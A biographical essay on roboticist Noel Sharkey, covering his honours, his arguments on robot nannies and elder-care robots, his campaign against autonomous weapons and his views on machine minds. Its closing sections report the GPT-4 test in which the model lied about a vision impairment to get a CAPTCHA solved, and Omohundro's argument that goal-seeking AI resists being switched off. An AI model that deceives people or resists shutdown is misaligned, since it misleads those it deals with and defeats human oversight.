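Robots and Avatars' biography of Sharkey gives 2009 as the end of the fellowship, while ICRAC's gives 2010. Without a grant record to confirm either date, 2010 is more likely. The roboticist Alan Winfield described a November 2009 meeting in a blog entry collected under Winfield (2009), in *Mimetic Factors in Health and Well-being*. Winfield, who had begun his own three-year fellowship that October, attended "along with the other senior media fellows", and he and Sharkey then stayed to brief the EPSRC's panel on the ethics of robots. Sharkey therefore seems to have still been a fellow near the end of 2009. Two standard three-year terms from 2004 would also have ended in 2010.

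Sheffield also gave him the title of professor of public engagement. He probably received it after his fellowship began, because the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, written during the fellowship, does not mention the title.

### Degrees, fellowships and awards

The letters after Sharkey's name stand for academic degrees, professional qualifications and memberships. The University of Sheffield lists most of them without dates. The table separates the ones that people normally apply for from the ones that others award.

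| Honour | Date | How people obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor of Science (DSc) | Undated | Application, with published research for examination |
| Fellow of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (FIET, formerly FIEE) | Undated | Application for senior membership |
| Fellow of the British Computer Society (FBCS) | Undated | Application for senior membership |
| Chartered electrical engineer and chartered IT professional (CITP) | Undated | Application and professional assessment |
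| Fellow of the Royal Institute of Navigation (FRIN) | Undated | Senior membership |
| Fellow of the Royal Society of Arts (FRSA) | Undated | Membership, by application or invitation |
| Rooke Medal, Royal Academy of Engineering | 2010 | Award to a team of five |
| Honorary doctorate in informatics, University of Skövde, Sweden | 2014 | Award |

Universities sometimes give the DSc as an honorary degree, but the biographies do not call Sharkey's honorary. He also belongs to the Experimental Psychology Society and to Equity, the actors' union.

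The Rooke Medal recognises the public promotion of engineering. Sharkey shared it with Winfield, Owen Holland, Karen Bultitude and Claire Rocks for Walking with Robots, an EPSRC-funded project that began in 2006. The University of Essex's *Royal Academy award for Walking with Robots* (2010) says the project provided robotics expertise at more than 100 events and reached over 80,000 people, with activities that included building robot gardens with schoolchildren and a sold-out debate on robot rights. Sharkey's share of this work is unclear. Winfield (2010) wrote that Rocks, who coordinated the network, "more than anyone made things happen".

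Of these awards, only the honorary doctorate went to Sharkey alone. The University of Skövde's *Guidelines for appointment of honorary doctors*, which date from ten years after his appointment, describe the degree as a way to honour people who have, for example, promoted research at the university.

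## The move to robot ethics and the campaign against autonomous weapons

In 2002 Sharkey told reporters that his robots at Magna were growing more intelligent every day. By September 2009 he had become a critic of how people talk about robots and of the work they plan to give them. That month he told *New Scientist* that the intelligence in AI belongs to the person who programs the machine, not to the machine. World of Weird Things' *artificial intelligence gets a reality check* (2009) reprinted his answer with approval.

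He already had some doubts. In 2005, Mind Hacks highlighted a radio interview in which he mused on the kinds of thinking that are beyond computers. But he also kept some of his enthusiasm. In an interview with cs4fn from about 2007, he said that people might later see the period as a golden age of robotics, and listed companion and military robots among the exciting developments.

When Sharkey turned to ethics in about 2006, his first concerns included robots looking after children, according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009). He learned of "killer robots" in early 2007 and spent six months reading US Air Force plans. That August *The Guardian* published his article "Robot wars are a reality". Although he objected to particular uses of the technology, two years later he still said that he loved AI and that it was going well, and he praised robots that clean, harvest crops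 or disarm bombs.

### Natural magic

An idea from "Artificial intelligence and natural magic", a 2006 paper by Amanda and Noel Sharkey, connects these objections. Natural magic is an old name for using tricks and illusions to make a machine seem alive. In the *New Scientist* interview, which Futurismic's *The dangerous dream of artificial intelligence* quotes at length, Sharkey traced the practice back to Hero of Alexandria, who he said built the first programmable robot in AD 60. He placed modern robots with silicone faces that imitate empathy in the same tradition, along with programs that search a database for a suitable reply. He did not object to the tricks themselves, and suggested that AI would progress faster if researchers admitted to them.

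Sharkey's argument starts from the human tendency to attribute minds to objects, even a sock with the vaguest suggestion of a face. Designers exploit this tendency, and robots trigger it more effectively than puppets because they combine looks, sound and movement with no visible puppeteer. Buyers and policy makers then mistake the appearance of understanding for real understanding, and give robots tasks that require it. Sharkey feared a "dystopian world" in which machines incapable of empathy or compassion fight wars, police the streets and care for vulnerable people.

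There is good evidence that people treat robots as if they were alive. In a 2006 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, preschool children said much the same things about Sony's robot dog AIBO as about a stuffed dog, but they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. Adults do it too. In the mid-1990s the roboticist Mark Tilden tested a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stamping on them, losing a leg each time. A US colonel stopped the test because he felt it was inhumane.

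The evidence that this illusion drives policy is much weaker. Governments have other reasons to want robots. Japan expected people over 65 to make up 34 per cent of its population by 2035, with too few young people to look after them. Armed forces want autonomy because one soldier cannot steer several robots at once, as Sharkey himself explained in *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (2008). So he also had to show, for each task, that robots could not do it properly.

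### Robots for children and the elderly

Japanese and South Korean companies were already selling robots that could play games with children, recognise their faces and alert an adult if they wandered off. Sharkey and Sharkey argued in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010) that the danger comes partly from how well such robots might work. A parent has to keep checking on a child in front of a television, but a robot that reliably kept the child safe and amused would let the parent stay away for hours or even days.

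The Sharkeys based their prediction of harm on attachment theory, which studies the bond between an infant and its main carer. A secure bond depends on a carer who notices what the infant needs and responds to it. A robot can respond promptly to a child's expression, but the right response depends on the cause. A child who has lost a toy and a child who has suffered abuse may cry in the same way. Telling these cases apart takes common sense about a vast number of situations, which the Sharkeys did not expect robots to have in the near future. They argued that a child left with a robot would at best form an insecure attachment to it, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

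Testing this by leaving babies with robots would be unethical, so they relied on indirect evidence. Toddlers who spent five months with a humanoid robot at a day-care centre bonded with it more than with a teddy bear. In Harry Harlow's 1950s experiments, baby monkeys clung to a cloth "mother" and explored more bravely when it was there, but they grew up rocking themselves and behaving abnormally towards other monkeys. Monkeys with a swinging cloth mother developed more normally, and those raised with dogs did better still.

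This is reasonable evidence against near-exclusive care by a robot, but weak evidence against a few hours a week for a child with attentive parents. The Sharkeys accepted this, and thought occasional use might do no more harm than a few hours of television. Much therefore depends on how many parents would rely on a robot for more than that, and the Sharkeys' evidence on this was poor. They quoted customer reviews of a Hello Kitty robot, including one from a mother who found her 18-month-old asleep around it at one in the morning, but they could not authenticate the reviews, and some read like satire.

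In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson agreed with many of their points but thought they had exaggerated the threat. The Sharkeys replied to her and other commentators in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010). They said that they had wanted to open a conversation and now found themselves in the middle ground.

Their paper on old age, *Granny and the robots*, is more favourable to robots. It lists six concerns: less human contact, a feeling of being treated as an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception and infantilisation, and the question of when an elderly person should control a robot. But it also quotes a woman whose husband, in hospital, had asked for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet on command would have spared him the wait. The Sharkeys' judgement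 of a robot depended largely on whether it obeyed the old person or served the convenience of the staff.

They were cautious about robot pets. One study found that AIBO reduced loneliness in care homes as much as a real dog did, but the control group received no visits at all, so almost any attention might have helped. The director of a Japanese home said residents lost interest in a talking robot after about a month. But Paro, a furry robot seal, seemed to get residents talking to one another.

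Sharkey also changed his view of deception. In 2008 he suggested that robot pets might succeed because people were "systematically deluded" about them, an argument he took from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. *Granny and the robots* says that this is an oversimplification, because an old person may enjoy acting as if a robot seal were alive while knowing that it is a machine. This explanation is more plausible for most owners, but less so for people with advanced dementia, who may not be able to tell the pretence from reality.

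### The warnings of 2008

In February 2008 Sharkey spoke at the Royal United Services Institute, a British military think tank. Times Higher Education reported his fear that the world was taking the first steps towards a robot arms race, and his warning that terrorists could build autonomous weapons from cheap parts without much skill.

The Register responded with a headline ending in "Aiee!" It mocked his estimate that a basic killer robot would cost £250 and an earlier remark that a robot might shoot a little girl for pointing her ice cream at it. The article suggested that journalists and "media profs" were caught in a loop of robot headlines. The criticism of presentation was fair, since Sharkey supplied vivid examples and newspapers printed them. But the article did not explain why the warning was wrong, and it quoted his statement that the machines were dumb and automatic, which does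 not predict a robot uprising. The NESS's *I for one welcome our new robotic overlords* (2008) took the same talk seriously as a warning about the near future.

Sharkey was right about cheap parts. Within a decade, Islamic State was dropping grenades on Iraqi troops from shop-bought drones. But people flew those drones by remote control, so they are weaker evidence for his point about autonomy.

### Why he thought robots could not fight lawfully

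The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) makes his fullest case that robots could meet neither requirement.

Sharkey thought robots lacked three things they would need to distinguish civilians from combatants. Their sensors might detect a human being, but little more. They had no usable definition of a civilian, because a program needs every element spelled out and the law defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. They also had no common sense or awareness of the battlefield. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a flying weapon that detects radar signals, checks them against a database and dives on the source of any that are not friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft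 station from one on the roof of a school.

Sharkey distinguished an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon that does the least damage around a target, and software can already help with this, so that a strike near a school of 200 children might kill 50 of them instead of all. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, which requires weighing lives against a military advantage that can't be measured in the same units. Sharkey held that only a human commander who can be held accountable for the decision should make it.

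Sharkey's remaining objection was about accountability. If a robot kills the wrong people, the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who chose to deploy it might be responsible, and each can blame the others.

Parts of this case are weaker now. Scientific American reported in the early years of his campaign that computers could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene, which image-recognition software now does easily. The argument about definitions also fits hand-written programs better than neural networks, which learn categories from examples without a definition, as Sharkey knew from his own research. But a network trained on pictures learns what people look like, and legal status often depends on what they are doing. A farmer with a rifle may be guarding sheep, and a soldier who has surrendered wears the same uniform as before. Better vision alone does not settle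 such cases, and it does not address the hard problem of proportionality or the question of blame.

### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, became Sharkey's regular opponent. Robohub's *Robot ethics (Part 1) with Noel Sharkey* (2009) introduced a pair of podcasts in which both men were asked the same questions.

Arkin compares robots with soldiers, whose record is poor, and does not expect the robots to behave perfectly. His main evidence in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) is a US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

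Arkin argues that a robot feels no fear or anger and need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person, and it need not force new information to fit what it already expects. That human failing may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot might also record abuses by the soldiers beside it. Arkin thinks there could be a moral duty to use such robots if they obeyed the law better than people.

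Sharkey answered that Arkin had not built a machine that could do any of this. Arkin's "ethical governor" is software that checks whether the rules permit an attack, but it depends on other systems that have not yet been developed to identify what is in front of the robot. Without them it cannot tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. The bad behaviour of some soldiers also does not show that robots would behave better. Sharkey wanted the money spent on training and supervising soldiers.

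He also accused Arkin of natural magic in words. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had warned colleagues about "wishful mnemonics", labels such as UNDERSTAND that describe what a programmer hopes a program does. Sharkey's example was Arkin's model of guilt:

IF *V*(guilt) > *Max*(guilt) THEN *P*(l-ethical) = ∅

Here *V*(guilt) is a number that rises each time a human reports an ethical violation. Once it passes the fixed limit *Max*(guilt), the robot has no lethal actions available and stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat that cuts off the heat at a certain temperature. He suggested "weapons disabler" as a more honest name, because "guilt" implies that the robot knows what it has done.

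Sharkey was right about the word, and the point matters if generals or ministers take it literally, but it is not an argument against the mechanism. In his own example, a court makes a care-home owner install a thermostat, and the residents stay warm even though the thermostat has no morals. A weapons disabler could likewise save lives, whatever it was called, if it worked.

Sharkey and Arkin were closer on the state of the technology than their debates suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin calls his own results "baby-steps" tested only in simulation, and supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. Scientific American reported that Sharkey had early on proposed nearly the same thing, a ban until the weapons could comply with the rules of war. By 2012 Sharkey wanted a total ban on development. Arkin objects that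 this would stop the research that could show whether robots protect civilians better, and that a ban would be as hard to enforce as the Pope's ban on the crossbow in 1139. Arkin later wrote that he did not favour lethal weapons of any sort, autonomous or not.

If Arkin's robots could be built, a permanent ban would need a justification other than their mistakes. Sparrow looked for one in *Robots and Respect* (2016) and concluded that the theory behind calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to support a prohibition. Because Sparrow was a founder of Sharkey's campaign group, his admission that the theory is weaker carries more weight than his support for a ban.

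### The campaign

Sharkey founded ICRAC in 2009 with Sparrow, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. In 2012 he held a Leverhulme Research Fellowship to assess battlefield robots. He was ICRAC's chair by 2013, when it released a scientists' call for a ban on autonomous weapons. ICRAC now lists him as chair emeritus. He was also co-director of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which he and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe set up in 2015 to promote the responsible design and use of robots in general.

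Sharkey wanted a new treaty because he thought existing law would apply too late. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons. But a robot that finds and follows people is not a weapon until someone arms it, and arming it may be simple, as it was with the Predator drone in 2001. He also doubted that a state in danger of losing a war would hold back.

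He took the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as his model, because coalitions of non-governmental organisations had brought them about without the United States, Russia or China. In 2012 he wrote that there had been little substantial use of either weapon since. Russia and Ukraine, however, have both used cluster munitions since 2022. In 2025 five European states on or near Russia's border moved to leave the landmine treaty, which suggests that such bans hold best while their members feel safe.

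ICRAC joined Human Rights Watch and other groups in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013. Sharkey said nation states were not discussing autonomous weapons in 2012, and the campaign helped put the subject on the United Nations agenda. States held their first informal talks in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers, and a formal group of government experts followed in 2017. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4.

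In late 2026, the campaign had still not achieved a ban, and no treaty on autonomous weapons was in force. The talks under the convention work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, and Russia has consistently opposed a new treaty. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding agreement by 2026, and the expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference late that year.

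### Machine minds and the fear of a takeover

Sharkey campaigned against robot weapons but never warned that robots would seize power. He told *New Scientist* that machines "do not have a will or a desire", so they would have no reason to want to take over. He complained that when he said this to newspaper reporters, they thanked him, hung up and never printed it.

People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, reply that a takeover does not require desire in the human sense. Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a system that chooses actions because they advance some goal will tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it will take an undefended queen. Sharkey's point about desire does not answer this argument, and he himself assumes, in his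 case against autonomous weapons, that a machine with no inner life can do terrible harm. A better defence of his position would be that machines are too limited to carry out such plans, but that defence becomes weaker as the technology improves.

He also questioned whether the mind is a kind of computation. He said that nobody has shown that it is, and that the mind could be a physical system that a computer cannot recreate. He told cs4fn that some scientists argue in a circle by reasoning that they can think and they are machines, so machines can think. He compared this to reasoning that all Greeks are mortal and all humans are mortal, so all humans are Greek.

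The logic is sound as far as it goes, because even if humans are machines, it doesn't follow that computers are the right kind of machine. Critics answer that if the brain follows physical laws and a computer can calculate what those laws produce, then a computer could in principle do whatever the brain does. To maintain Sharkey's doubt, one must hold either that some of the brain's physics can't be calculated closely enough, or that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Only the first of these would limit what a computer can do, and an AI would not have to copy the brain to outperform it.

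Sharkey made one prediction about robots' abilities that can now be checked. When cs4fn asked him whether robots can be creative, he said no, and added that the same answer might apply to whether a robot could lie.

The evidence is against Sharkey on creativity. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and automatic tests pick out the best, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids, of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method known for that case until then, published by Volker Strassen in 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve's makers did not know the new method themselves, so they cannot simply be given the credit for finding it. This is a problem for Sharkey's claim in 2009 that the intelligence belongs to whoever made the program.

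Lying is a harder case because, strictly speaking, a liar must believe one thing and intend the listener to believe another. OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4 describes a test in which the model asked a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model, which testers had told to reason aloud, wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. A model can therefore produce a plan to mislead someone and carry it out, whether or not it has beliefs as a human liar does.

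Sharkey also told cs4fn that no machine has ever felt or seen anything. Neither case bears on this claim, because a program can find an algorithm or deceive a worker without any experience of doing so.
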